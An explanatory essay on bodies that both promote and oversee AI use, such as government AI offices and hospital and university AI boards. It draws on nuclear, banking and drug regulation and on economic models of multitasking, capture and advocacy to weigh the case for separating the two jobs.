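# Institutions that both promote and police the use of AI

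## What the two jobs are and how one body comes to hold both

Over the past few years, governments, hospitals and universities have set up offices, officers and committees to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these bodies have two jobs, promotion and oversight. Promotion means work to increase the use of AI, such as funding, licences, training, pilot projects and the removal of barriers. Oversight means work to find and limit harm, which includes reviewing proposals, testing systems, attaching conditions, refusing permission, monitoring systems already in use and enforcing the rules. A body with a formal duty to do both has a dual mandate.

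The term "dual mandate" is older than AI governance. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, uses it for its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose critics saw a conflict of interest in promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety. Some dual mandates cause no trouble. A course that teaches nurses to spot a chatbot's mistakes, for example, both promotes AI and limits harm. Mandates conflict when they require a body to support and restrain the same people or firms, for example by paying for a start-up's pilot and then ruling on whether the pilot was safe. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes policy standards, sets a stricter test. *The Governance of Regulatory Agencies* (Warren, 2015) reports that under this test, none of a regulator's functions should limit, or appear to compromise, its ability to carry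 out the others.

Three kinds of AI body commonly hold both jobs. Government AI offices apply rules to companies or to the state's own systems while encouraging wider use of AI. Hospital AI boards, made up of clinicians, managers and technical staff, choose AI tools, introduce them into care and monitor how they perform. University AI committees set rules for how staff and students may use AI, and often arrange licences and training.

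### Why the jobs arrive together

A new technology has no established regulator, and the body that knows it best is usually the one already working to develop it. American nuclear power is an example. Until 1954, federal law gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy, which the Atomic Energy Commission managed. Congress then opened the field to private companies, mostly to protect the country's lead over other nations, especially the Soviet Union, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). The new law required the Commission both to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock, who were staff historians at the successor agency, judge that these functions were in many ways inseparable but proved incompatible inside a single agency.

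Governments tend to give new problems to authorities that already exist. At a 2014 OECD roundtable on competition authorities, Allan Fels, formerly Australia's chief competition regulator, likened this habit to dumping in the North Sea. The European Union's approach to AI partly fits this pattern. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the new office inside the Commission's existing digital department, citing urgency, before the Union's AI Act had become law. It described the Union's aim as a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks.

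Another reason is that few people have the expertise to judge an AI system, and those who do are often the people able to build or deploy one. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued joint guidance that CHAI (2025) presented as internal governance to help health systems adopt AI safely and "at scale". According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), each hospital is expected to have a formal structure for selecting, implementing and overseeing AI tools, with a committee that executives versed in AI assemble and lead. A hospital that finds one such executive is unlikely to hire a second to challenge the first one's decisions. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, which pools recommendations from published frameworks, also mixes the roles within the committee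 by including AI developers alongside clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients.

Even if there were plenty of experts, the paperwork for the two jobs would overlap. Suppose a hospital ward wants software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The share of cases it catches and the number of false alarms it raises bear on both whether it is worth buying and whether it is safe. An interviewee in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), a study of how organisations take up AI, described a process that evaluates an idea's business case and then its risk. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget's rules for American federal agencies' own use of AI, requires a single impact assessment to cover a system's expected benefit and its possible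 effects on privacy and civil rights. Carrigan's doctoral dissertation on regulators with several purposes gives this overlap as one reason why such mandates persist, since tasks may still need close coordination when their goals conflict.

### A ladder of arrangements

Institutions can separate the jobs of promoting and policing AI use to varying degrees. The most useful question about any arrangement is who decides when the two jobs conflict.

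| Arrangement | Who settles a clash | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person with both jobs | That person, alone | Chief AI officers in US federal agencies |
| One committee with both jobs | The members, by vote or consensus | Many hospital AI boards |
| Separate units under one head | The head of the organisation | European AI Office |
| Separate bodies under one ministry | The minister | US offshore oil after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill |
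| Fully independent bodies | The legislature, the courts or the head of government | US nuclear power after the 1974 reorganisation |

When one person holds both jobs, the conflict between them may leave no written record. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes chief AI officers as responsible both for ensuring compliance with AI policy and for championing their agency's AI strategy. An officer who overrules their own objection doesn't write a memo about it. A committee at least keeps minutes. Separate units have to take their disagreements to a director, and separate bodies have to take them to a minister, so greater separation tends to produce more written evidence for outsiders to judge.

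The middle rung is internal separation, where both jobs stay in one organisation but go to different people with different reporting lines. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists both an "AI Safety" unit and an "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" unit. A full split, which covers the top two rungs, moves promotion and oversight into separate bodies with separate heads and budgets. An institution on any rung can also add independent review, meaning assessment by someone who neither built the system nor gains from its approval.

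An organisation chart shows only roughly where an institution sits on the ladder. In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organise their regulators, Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out that separate buildings, unconnected computer systems or different professional training can keep colleagues apart within one agency, so that its scientists and auditors, for example, may hardly deal with one another. Managers can create this separation deliberately or by accident.

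A body's independence from politicians and the separation of its tasks are different design choices, though people often confuse them. Carrigan and Poole call the first vertical structure, meaning how far elected officials can direct the body, and the second horizontal structure, meaning which tasks it has. The usual ways to limit politicians' control are fixed terms, leaders whom politicians can remove only for good cause, and income from fees instead of an annual appropriation. In its work on competition authorities, the OECD also treats multifunction agencies and independence from government as separate questions.

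A body can be independent of politicians without separating the two jobs, and it can separate them without being independent. The Atomic Energy Commission sat outside the cabinet departments, under five commissioners, and still held both jobs. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice has one main task, litigation, but works inside a department whose head the president appoints. On the ladder, the steps from one person to separate bodies under a ministry divide the tasks, while the last step also removes the minister. When a reform changes both things at once, researchers cannot tell which of them made the difference. Carrigan and Poole also stress that formal independence can mean little in practice, because leaders whom nobody can dismiss may still depend on politicians for next year's money.

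### Signs of which job is winning

An institution's charter seldom ranks the two duties, which leaves the institution room to decide which comes first. Researchers who study public agencies call this leeway "priority goal ambiguity." The evidence of what an institution has decided is in how it acts.

Refusals are the clearest sign that a body is using its oversight powers. A body that has never refused anything may lack the power or the will to refuse, or may have received no bad proposals. But promoters refuse things too. In the interviews for *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, ideas were dropped at the business-case stage as well as the risk stage, so a count of refusals means little without the reasons. Strict oversight may also lead staff who expect a refusal to turn to shadow AI, tools used without the institution's approval or knowledge. The board's record then looks strict but omits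 any harm from those tools.

An oversight body can restrict the use of AI more by attaching conditions to its approvals than by refusing them. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease tools, proposes that a hospital's oversight body approve the intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses, monitoring measures and incident-reporting route. An approval that confines a tool to adults in one clinic and requires a check after three months limits its use, provided somebody carries out the check.

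Withdrawals can show that a body still monitors AI tools after launch, though a tool could also be withdrawn because the vendor raised its price. Federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the Office of Management and Budget's minimum safeguards. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A year without withdrawals could mean that the agency screened well at the start or that nobody checked afterward.

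Waivers can also weaken rules without anyone breaking them. A waiver is a recorded decision to excuse one system from a required safeguard. The Office of Management and Budget lets a chief AI officer grant one if the safeguard would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A waiver granted because of risk may be good oversight, but a long run of waivers granted for the sake of operations suggests that the agency is putting promotion before oversight. Agencies have to publish a summary of each waiver, so this sign is easier to follow than most.

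Changing a system's risk category is less visible than granting a waiver. The federal rules list kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, but if an official documents that a particular case does not meet the definition, the minimum safeguards no longer apply. Limited pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Some of these decisions are plainly right, such as exempting software that only formats letters in a benefits office and does not decide claims. Others could be ways to avoid the rules. An outsider would want to know how often officials reclassify systems in the listed categories, and whether pilots ever end. An agency with no waivers may have complied in full, or may have classed so few systems as high-impact that it never needed one.

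Staff and budget shares are easy to compare but can mislead. One reviewer whose refusals are final can have more influence than ten trainers. Job titles can mislead too, since an "AI governance lead" may spend the week negotiating licences. Money still matters, because monitoring takes people. Ease of measurement also matters. Carrigan and Poole describe agencies with several goals drifting towards those that are easy to achieve or measure, and a body can count the tools it has launched far more easily than the harms it has prevented.

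The most telling sign may be who makes the final decision and whom that person answers to. Risk acceptance is the formal decision that a system's remaining risk is tolerable and that people may use the system. The Office of Management and Budget requires an independent review of high-impact uses before this step, but encourages agencies to give the decision to officials accountable for the system's mission outcome. These officials know the work well, but they also have a good deal to gain from the system going live.

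The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. Walker and Wellock recount that the Commission's panel of outside experts had reservations, but the commissioners, who made the final decision and had a duty to promote the industry, granted the construction permit anyway. One such override proves little, because decision-makers may properly consider factors that a technical panel does not. A series of overrides in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

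### An invented board that approves 98 of 100 proposals

A hypothetical hospital board considers 100 AI proposals in a year and approves 98. Whether it is a rubber stamp depends on how many of the 100 were seriously flawed and which two it refused. If only two were flawed and the board refused both, it made no mistakes. If twenty were flawed and it refused two of them, it let eighteen through. If twenty were flawed and it refused two sound proposals instead, it let all twenty through.

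All three versions of the board report the same 98% approval rate. If *f* is the share of proposals that are flawed, *c* is the share of flawed proposals the board refuses, and *w* is the share of sound ones it refuses by mistake, then the refusal rate is *fc* + (1 − *f*)*w*. The published figure fixes that sum at 0.02 but leaves *f*, *c* and *w* unknown. A count of forty refusals would be just as hard to interpret, since the board might have received sixty bad proposals.

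A 98% approval rate is roughly what a working screen should produce if staff received 160 ideas, rejected 60 and sent half of the rest back for revision before the vote, but not if the 100 forms went straight to the board and came out unchanged. The conditions attached to the 98 approvals would also help show whether the screen works, as would the following year's monitoring reports and incidents.

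The board could also measure *c* directly. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) did this with simulated boards whose members were language models, giving every board the same analysis of each proposal. The study treated high approval of flawed proposals as a sign of failed scrutiny. It also tested whether votes changed when the same proposal was labeled as coming from a human or from an AI. The simulation is not evidence of how hospital boards vote, but a real board could use the same measure. If its members agreed to the exercise, it could include a few proposals with known defects among those they review and count how many they approved.

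Independent reviewers could instead re-examine a random sample of the approvals, but the sample would need to be fairly large. If 12 of the 98 approved tools were seriously flawed, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

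## The case for separating promotion from oversight

Supporters of separation argue that a body with both jobs will neglect oversight, even if its staff are honest and its charter ranks the two duties equally. Carrigan describes this view as the conventional wisdom behind the overhauls that followed the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear meltdown.

In March 2010 a committee of the House of Representatives discussed whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should keep supervising commercial banks while it set monetary policy. Critics said that monetary policy took attention away from supervision. They also warned that the Federal Reserve might be tempted to hide its own mistakes by setting policy to protect the struggling banks it supervised. An AI office that both promotes and oversees AI could face the same temptation. If it has paid for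 a pilot that turns out to be unsafe, closing the pilot means admitting that it spent the money badly.

### The multitask model

Much of the economic theory behind the argument starts with how employers pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use schoolteachers as an example. Critics expect teachers who are paid according to test scores to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and give up work on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. These teachers may work harder than before, but on fewer parts of their job.

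In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort and sees only imperfect measures of the results, so it pays a fixed salary plus a commission on what it can measure. How tiring the work is depends on the worker's total effort, so an hour on one task makes an hour on another more tiring. Up to some limit, though, people are content to work for a flat salary and will divide their hours however the employer asks.

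A worker on commission spends each hour on whichever task earns more, and so will do both tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If nobody can measure one of the tasks, the employer can't pay commission on it, and any commission on the other will lead the worker to spend every hour on the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no commission at all, however easy the other task is to measure.

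A commission on a noisy measure has a further cost, because the worker can lose pay through bad luck and will want compensation for that if they dislike risk. In the model the compensation is ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the commission rate and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. Doubling the commission rate quadruples this cost.

The argument assumes that the tasks compete for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other. In that case the advice reverses, and the employer should reward the measurable task more strongly because work on it makes the other one easier. Training nurses to spot a chatbot's mistakes may be such a task. Persuading a ward to adopt a new tool probably isn't, because it takes time away from testing.

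### A 40-hour week with two jobs

Suppose a hospital's AI official works 40 hours a week. Preparing a small tool for use takes four hours, and a proper safety check takes another four. One tool in five is flawed, and a check always finds the flaw. A sound tool is worth $10,000 to the hospital, while a flawed one costs it $40,000 if it is used.

On a flat salary, the official prepares five tools, checks them all and refuses the flawed one, as the hospital asks. The four sound tools, worth $40,000, go into use.

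Now the hospital adds a bonus of $50 for every tool adopted. It also offers $50 for every harm prevented, but a harm that never happened is hard to prove, so only one catch in ten earns the bonus. One check in five finds a flaw, so a check earns the official $1 on average. It also costs the official $10 on average, because a refused tool earns no adoption bonus. If the official instead spends those four hours preparing another tool and skips its check, the official earns $50.

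The official therefore prepares ten tools and checks none, and the adoption count rises from four to ten. Eight sound tools bring the hospital $80,000 and two flawed ones cost it $80,000, so its net gain for the week is zero. To make a check pay as well as an adoption, the hospital would have to offer $3,000 for each credited catch, sixty times the adoption bonus. The official would receive that reward about once in fifty checks, and few people would want their pay to depend on something so infrequent.

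The result also depends on how much damage flawed tools do. If each flawed tool did $20,000 of damage, ten unchecked tools would be worth as much to the hospital as four checked ones. If each did less, the bonus would be the better policy.

Hiring a second official lets the hospital divide the jobs:

| Two officials, one week | Prepared | Checked | Adopted | Flawed and adopted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
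| Both do both jobs on a flat salary | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | $80,000 |
| Both do both jobs with an adoption bonus | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 | $0 |
| One promotes for a bonus, one checks on a flat salary | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | $80,000 |

Separating promotion from oversight protects the hospital from the effects of the bonus, but in this case flat pay for everyone works at least as well. Separation is better if the bonus makes the promoter work harder, or if adoption would still be attractive without the bonus.

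Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design covers the case where the employer wants the extra work. In their model, an employer can divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They find that only one person should be responsible for each task, and that one worker should take all the tasks that are hardest to measure. That worker gets a weaker commission and a lighter load. The other can have a strong commission, because that job has no hard-to-measure work to neglect.

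They caution that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work, since a worker who produces something often has to look after its quality too. The model is also about dividing work between jobs, so it supports assigning promotion and oversight to two colleagues in one office as strongly as assigning them to two agencies.

Employers can also forbid activities that compete with work they cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom see rigid bureaucratic rules as a sensible response to poor measurement. They find that even a valuable activity may be worth forbidding because it tempts people to spend too much time on it. Their example is personal business during working hours. By the same logic, a hospital might bar its safety reviewer from joining launch teams, however useful the reviewer would be there.

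### Careers and clear missions

Public officials seldom receive a bonus for each tool, but Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that their careers provide much of the incentive that bonuses provide in companies. Officials want promotion, re-election or a good job in the private sector, and they get these by showing talent at something other people are watching.

In Tirole's account, results reveal talent only on tasks where the official has made an effort. Employers therefore watch the task they expect officials to work on, and officials work on the task they expect employers to watch. Tirole compares this to students choosing between mathematics and Latin. If universities select on mathematics grades, able students neglect Latin, so Latin grades become a poor guide to ability and universities have no reason to start using them. Officials could in principle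 divide their effort between two tasks, but in one simple version of the model this balance breaks down if they even slightly prefer one of them.

An AI committee's work on adoption is more visible than its work on oversight. An AI officer can list forty launches on a CV but has no comparable way to list accidents that never happened. A flat salary doesn't change this, so supporters of separation think better pay rules are not enough and promotion and oversight must be split.

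Two unranked duties can also leave staff unsure what their organisation wants. In another version of Tirole's model, half the officials in an agency pursue one goal and half pursue the other. Outsiders cannot tell which officials are pursuing which goal, so they give less credit for success and less blame for failure. In the examples Tirole worked out with Dewatripont, officials put in less effort than they would under a single clear mission. Tirole draws on *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, which found that clear goals worked well at the US Social Security Administration, whose job is to pay benefits accurately and on time.

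Wilson also saw a drawback to a clear mission. An agency that has one gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. His example is intelligence officers at the CIA, who worry too little about counterintelligence. Oversight is likely to suffer in the same way if it is a side task in an organisation devoted to adoption, but it would be the mission of a separate body.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the multitask model to American federal agencies and predicts that they will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen simply because Congress cannot be sure of officials' aims and so judges them by results it can see. The officials need not be lazy or corrupt, or even disagree with Congress. Biber cites Wilson's example of the FBI, which for a long time concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings,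 partly because these were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and other organised crime. Hard-to-measure goals are also common. Biber cites research by Chun and Rainey (2005), which found goal ambiguity widespread among federal agencies.

The main case in Biber's article is the US Forest Service. In 1960 and 1976 Congress passed laws requiring the service to look after wildlife, recreation, soil and scenery as well as timber. Logging in the national forests nevertheless reached historic highs in the 1980s. The service was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depends on the old forests that loggers were cutting. In a 1990 survey, the service's own employees described it as heavily focused on timber.

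The Forest Service is an imperfect test of the theory because President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled its budget also pressed for more timber. Biber accepts this but argues that the service had its own reasons for neglecting wildlife data, including its staff's professional background and the strong culture that new recruits absorbed.

### Capture

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. Biber's predictions do not depend on capture, so an agency that has not been captured could still neglect oversight.

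Tirole's theory of capture, developed with the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, starts from the fact that officials usually know more than the legislators and voters they answer to. Firms and other interest groups therefore have a reason to get officials to release only the information that helps them. Groups with more to gain from a decision will try harder. One defence is to set fixed rules, so that less depends on what officials choose to report. If every AI tool must pass the same test, a friendly official has less to offer a firm than if the official can approve any tool that seems safe.

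A dual mandate could make it easier for industry to capture a regulator. A body that promotes AI needs firms to join its pilots and share their data, so its staff depend on the same firms they will later judge. Suppose a ministry's AI office runs a pilot of benefits software with a vendor and finds that the software wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. The minister will hear of this only if the office reports it, and both the office and the vendor want the pilot to look successful. A separate body with its own access to the records would not have that reason to keep quiet. Separation only partly protects against capture, because a regulator that handles only safety may also depend on the industry for information and expert staff.

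### Two investigators instead of one

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to have different people look for opposing evidence, based on what it takes to motivate them to search. Courts, for example, have a prosecutor and a defence lawyer rather than a single impartial investigator, and governments have separate ministries for industry and the environment.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a simple form of the model. A decision maker can move in either of two directions or leave things as they are. For example, a hospital with an AI pilot should expand it if there is evidence only of benefit, end it if there is evidence only of harm, and leave it unchanged if there is evidence of both or neither. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator has searched or exactly what the search found, so the investigator's pay can depend only on the decision.

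Suppose that searching one side takes the investigator effort worth $600 and turns up evidence 40% of the time. The hospital pays the investigator $2,500 if it ends or expands the pilot and nothing if the pilot stays unchanged. Searching one side earns $1,000 on average, or $400 after subtracting the effort. Searching both sides leads to a change only if exactly one search succeeds, because conflicting findings cancel out. This happens 48% of the time, so the expected pay is $1,200, which only covers the effort of the two searches. The investigator therefore searches one side and stops.

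The hospital could raise the fee, but it would have to pay $7,500 per change to make searching both sides as attractive as searching one. The hospital would then expect to pay $3,600 for $1,200 worth of effort. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee would work, because a second search would be at least as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one.

With two investigators, the hospital can pay one $2,500 only if it expands the pilot and the other $2,500 only if it ends the pilot. Each gets paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. Each therefore earns $600 on average, exactly the cost of their effort, and the hospital gets both searches for an average of $1,200.

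Nobody pays safety reviewers a fee for each pilot they cancel, and doing so would probably be a bad idea. In practice the fee stands for whatever people gain from a decision, such as professional standing, so the model would apply to a review team that earns respect for stopping a bad tool. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators. It also considers contracts that depend on the information supplied as well as the decision.

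The version by Beniers and colleagues assumes that investigators cannot forge or conceal evidence, which is optimistic when investigators have an interest in the outcome. But using investigators with opposing interests may also reduce concealment. They cite work by Milgrom and Roberts (1986) in which a decision maker who takes information at face value is more likely to receive information when several parties have conflicting interests.

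Beniers and colleagues also find that it can be cheaper for advocates to work in turn, because the decision maker can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found. European spending ministries, for example, propose their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, working in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. A committee that reads a sponsor's business case before it commissions a safety review already follows this order.

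In the advocates model, a third party hears both sides and decides, which resembles separate units under one head more than two independent agencies. Tirole's work on public enterprises goes further and supports letting the more cautious side decide. Suppose a public enterprise needs money for a project in two instalments, and the first runs far over budget. A government that weighs every cost and benefit will regret having started, but it will still pay the second instalment if finishing the project is worth more than that instalment, because the first is already spent. The managers know this and have little reason to control their spending. Tirole would therefore give the decision on the second instalment, after an overrun, to a finance ministry that cares mainly about the budget. This works only if the prime minister stays out, since a prime minister who weighed every cost and benefit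 would recreate the original problem.

The same reasoning could apply to safety tests. A team might skip bias testing during a pilot and ask for approval once staff rely on the tool. A fair-minded director may well approve it, because withdrawing it would now cause more disruption than the remaining risk seems to justify. Other teams would learn that they can skip tests without penalty. A reviewer with the final say, and no duty to count the tool's benefits, could make the threat of refusal credible, but would also refuse some tools that would have done more good than harm.

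### Whether better measurement would be enough

The main reply is that if poor measurement causes the neglect, institutions should improve the measurement and keep the jobs together. The multitask model supports this in principle. An employer who can measure oversight more accurately can afford a real reward for it, and once an extra hour earns the same in either job, the official has no reason to neglect one. In the hospital example, if every catch earned credit instead of one in ten, the reward needed to make a check worthwhile would fall from $3,000 to $300.

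Biber agrees that agencies have some incentive to improve their own measures but sees several obstacles. Some goals, such as preserving scenic beauty, are partly matters of taste. Others cost too much to measure. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking annual changes in one bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies also tend to recruit people who believe in the main mission, and those people may have little interest in measuring the damage it causes.

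Legislatures can impose checks on an agency without splitting it. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Congress can also have a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or, as with endangered species, rule on whether they meet a minimum standard. Biber thinks such arrangements will often be more practical than a split, because some goals are too closely connected to divide among agencies.

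For AI, better measurement is most likely to work where harms are frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace to the tool. When a hospital uses software that warns of sepsis, a ward's records can show within days which patients had sepsis and which cases the software missed, so the hospital can reward accuracy as well as use. Planted proposals, like those suggested earlier for the invented hospital board, test a committee's screening only for the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant.

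Rare harms are much harder to use as a measure. Suppose a hospital runs 20 AI tools, and under careless oversight each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious accident in any year. Careful oversight would halve that risk. The hospital would have no serious accident in about 90% of years with careless oversight, and in about 95% with careful oversight. Even over ten years, a carelessly overseen hospital would have a better than one in three chance of a clean record. Its managers could learn almost nothing from the accident count about whether the committee was doing its job.

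Across 500 such hospitals, careless oversight would lead to about 50 serious accidents a year and careful oversight to about 25. A national body that pooled the reports could therefore see whether a new kind of review was working, even though no single committee could. But it would need hospitals to report their accidents, and a committee that gets its credit from AI adoption has little reason to report them, so someone else would have to collect the figures.

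## The case for keeping both jobs in one body

Defenders of the dual mandate argue that people learn how a system fails by putting it to use. They therefore doubt that an outsider would know which accident figures to ask for, and they argue that an overseer who never helps to introduce AI tools will end up judging them from paperwork.

Suppose a hospital adopts software that drafts letters for patients going home. The vendor's test report gives an error rate of 2%, but the ward's nurses notice that most of the errors concern patients transferred from a neighbouring hospital, whose allergy records arrive as scanned images that the software ignores. A reviewer who had helped to set up the software would know to ask about scanned records, while one who had read only the report would accept the low error rate. Hospital leaders make their own version of the argument that helping to introduce AI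 makes people better at checking it, but central bankers have developed it most fully.

### Why the Federal Reserve wanted to keep supervising banks

In January 2010, while Congress was considering whether to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, sent senators a paper arguing that supervision and central banking each improved the other (Federal Reserve, 2010). The Federal Reserve's economists forecast the economy and its traders worked in financial markets every day, so it could model how much the largest banks would lose in a deeper recession, as it did in the stress test of 2009. Supervision also helped it manage crises. After the stock market crash of October 1987, its examiners inside the big banks looked for funding pressures and likely losses, and senior officials used the examiners' findings when urging the banks to keep lending to securities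 firms.

The paper also explained why reports from another agency would be a poor substitute. Staff who have examined loans themselves can judge what a struggling bank's collateral is worth. Only a body with legal authority over a bank can make it answer questions, and relaying them through a separate supervisor with its own priorities would take too long in a crisis.

*Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) tested part of this argument. Regulators gave each American bank a confidential rating from 1, for no significant concerns, to 5, for a high probability of failure. The paper found that the share of all bank assets held by banks rated 5 could have improved the forecasts of three commercial forecasters and the Federal Reserve's own staff. When that share was one percentage point higher, unemployment a year later was more than a quarter of a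 point above the forecasts, and inflation was 1.33 points below them. Publicly available figures on the banks' health did not account for the result.

They then looked at how members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voted between 1968 and 1994. As the share of assets in the weakest banks rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, the probability that a member would vote for tighter policy fell from nearly 40% to under 10%, with other factors held at their averages. The probability of a vote to ease rose from under 5% to 23%. Committee members seem to have used the ratings, and in the direction the forecast errors would justify.

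All three researchers had posts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and their evidence supports something short of a full merger of the jobs. The staff who wrote the Federal Reserve's forecasts worked for the supervisor, but they missed the warning as badly as the commercial forecasters did because most of them were not allowed to see the ratings. Peek and colleagues accept that a separate supervisor could pass the ratings on, but they doubt that a recipient without supervisory experience could interpret them. For example, regulators may have hesitated to give the largest banks a 5, so a 4 at a very large bank sometimes meant what a 5 meant elsewhere. An AI reviewer who receives incident reports from twenty wards could have the same difficulty if some wards record every near miss and others record only injuries.

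Studies have reached different conclusions about whether combining monetary policy and bank supervision harms either job. Di Noia and Di Giorgio, in *Should Banking Supervision and Monetary Policy Tasks be Given to Different Agencies?*, found considerably higher and more volatile inflation in countries where the central bank was the only bank supervisor. Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima studied 25 industrialised countries from 1960 to 2018, with more controls, and found no significant effect. Seventeen of those countries never changed their arrangements, so there were few reforms to study. Inflation is also a poor measure of whether supervision suffers. An article on the economics site VoxEU describes suggestive evidence that credit booms turn into crises less often where central banks supervise. However, Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Vasso Ioannidou, which found that the Federal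 Reserve relaxes its supervision when it tightens monetary policy. A defender could call that sensible coordination, since higher interest rates already strain the banks, but a critic could see it as supervision giving way to monetary policy.

The critics include US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in 2025 called the Federal Reserve's combination of regulating banks, lending to them and influencing their profits "an unavoidable conflict", according to the television station KVIA. Supervision, including the Federal Reserve's, had significant shortcomings before the financial crisis, as Bernanke conceded in his paper, and having the information did not ensure that anyone acted on it.

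### Information without an adoption target

The central-bank evidence strongly supports the claim that overseers need information from the people who run a system. That does not mean managers should judge the overseer by how many people adopt the system. Bernanke's case did not depend on rating bank examiners by how much their banks lent.

Supporters of a split can answer each of the Federal Reserve's reasons without making the overseer promote AI as well. A hospital's safety reviewer could test the letter-drafting software on the ward and spend a few weeks there each year to gain practical experience. Direct access to the software's logs would avoid the delay of asking for them. A national AI regulator's equivalent of the Federal Reserve's legal authority would be the power to inspect systems and question the staff who use them.

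The argument for a single body would still hold if staff spoke freely only to colleagues who shared their goals. That may be partly true, since a nurse might tell the person who installed the software about a fault but hesitate to tell an inspector. However, the installer then has to pass on bad news about their own project. The choice between one body and two depends on whether more information is lost between the ward and the inspector or between the installer and the board, and the banking studies cannot settle that for AI.

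### The harm a refusal does

Refusing a useful tool can also hurt people. Economists have studied this most closely in drug regulation, where a regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by refusing or delaying a good one. Patients injured by an approved drug can often trace the injury to it, and they have lawyers and reporters to help them, but patients who die waiting for a drug are recorded as having died of their disease.

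In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the law. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries.

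The asymmetry between credit and blame distorts decisions. If a tool would bring benefit *b* and do harm *h*, a reviewer who counted both fully would approve it when *b* is greater than *h*. But if the public gives the reviewer credit for only a share *q* of the benefits and blame for a share *p* of the harms, a reviewer who cares about reputation will approve the tool only when *qb* is greater than *ph*. The benefit must then be more than *p*/*q* times the harm.

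A hospital might consider software that moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue for reading scans. The software would save ten patients a year, but two others would die because their scans waited longer. Suppose the reviewer would be blamed for both deaths but credited, on average, with only one of the ten rescues. The reviewer refuses, and eight more people die each year than if the hospital had used the software. Defenders of the dual mandate want someone involved in the decision whose job is to consider the ten patients it would save. Critics of nuclear regulators similarly accuse them of being too cautious.

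Many business leaders believe caution is the larger risk with AI. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved AI. Yet 62% of those executives thought people overstated the risk of such use compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

The argument holds only if harms are easier to see than benefits, as they usually are with drugs. With AI, the benefits are often easier to see. When software wrongly rejects a claim for disability benefit, the claimant receives what looks like an ordinary refusal letter, while the department's annual report includes the hours that the software saved. If officials get full credit for the benefits and blame for only a tenth of the harms, they will approve software that does almost ten times as much harm as good. Giving them a duty to promote AI would make this error worse.

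Supporters of splitting the jobs reply that a reviewer can consider benefits without promoting anything. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and the law requires it to work promptly, but its staff do not market the drugs. Patients can also draw attention to the harm caused by delay. AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Refusals are sometimes rewarded too. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held back thalidomide, received a medal from President Kennedy, but only because the damage in other countries showed what she had prevented.

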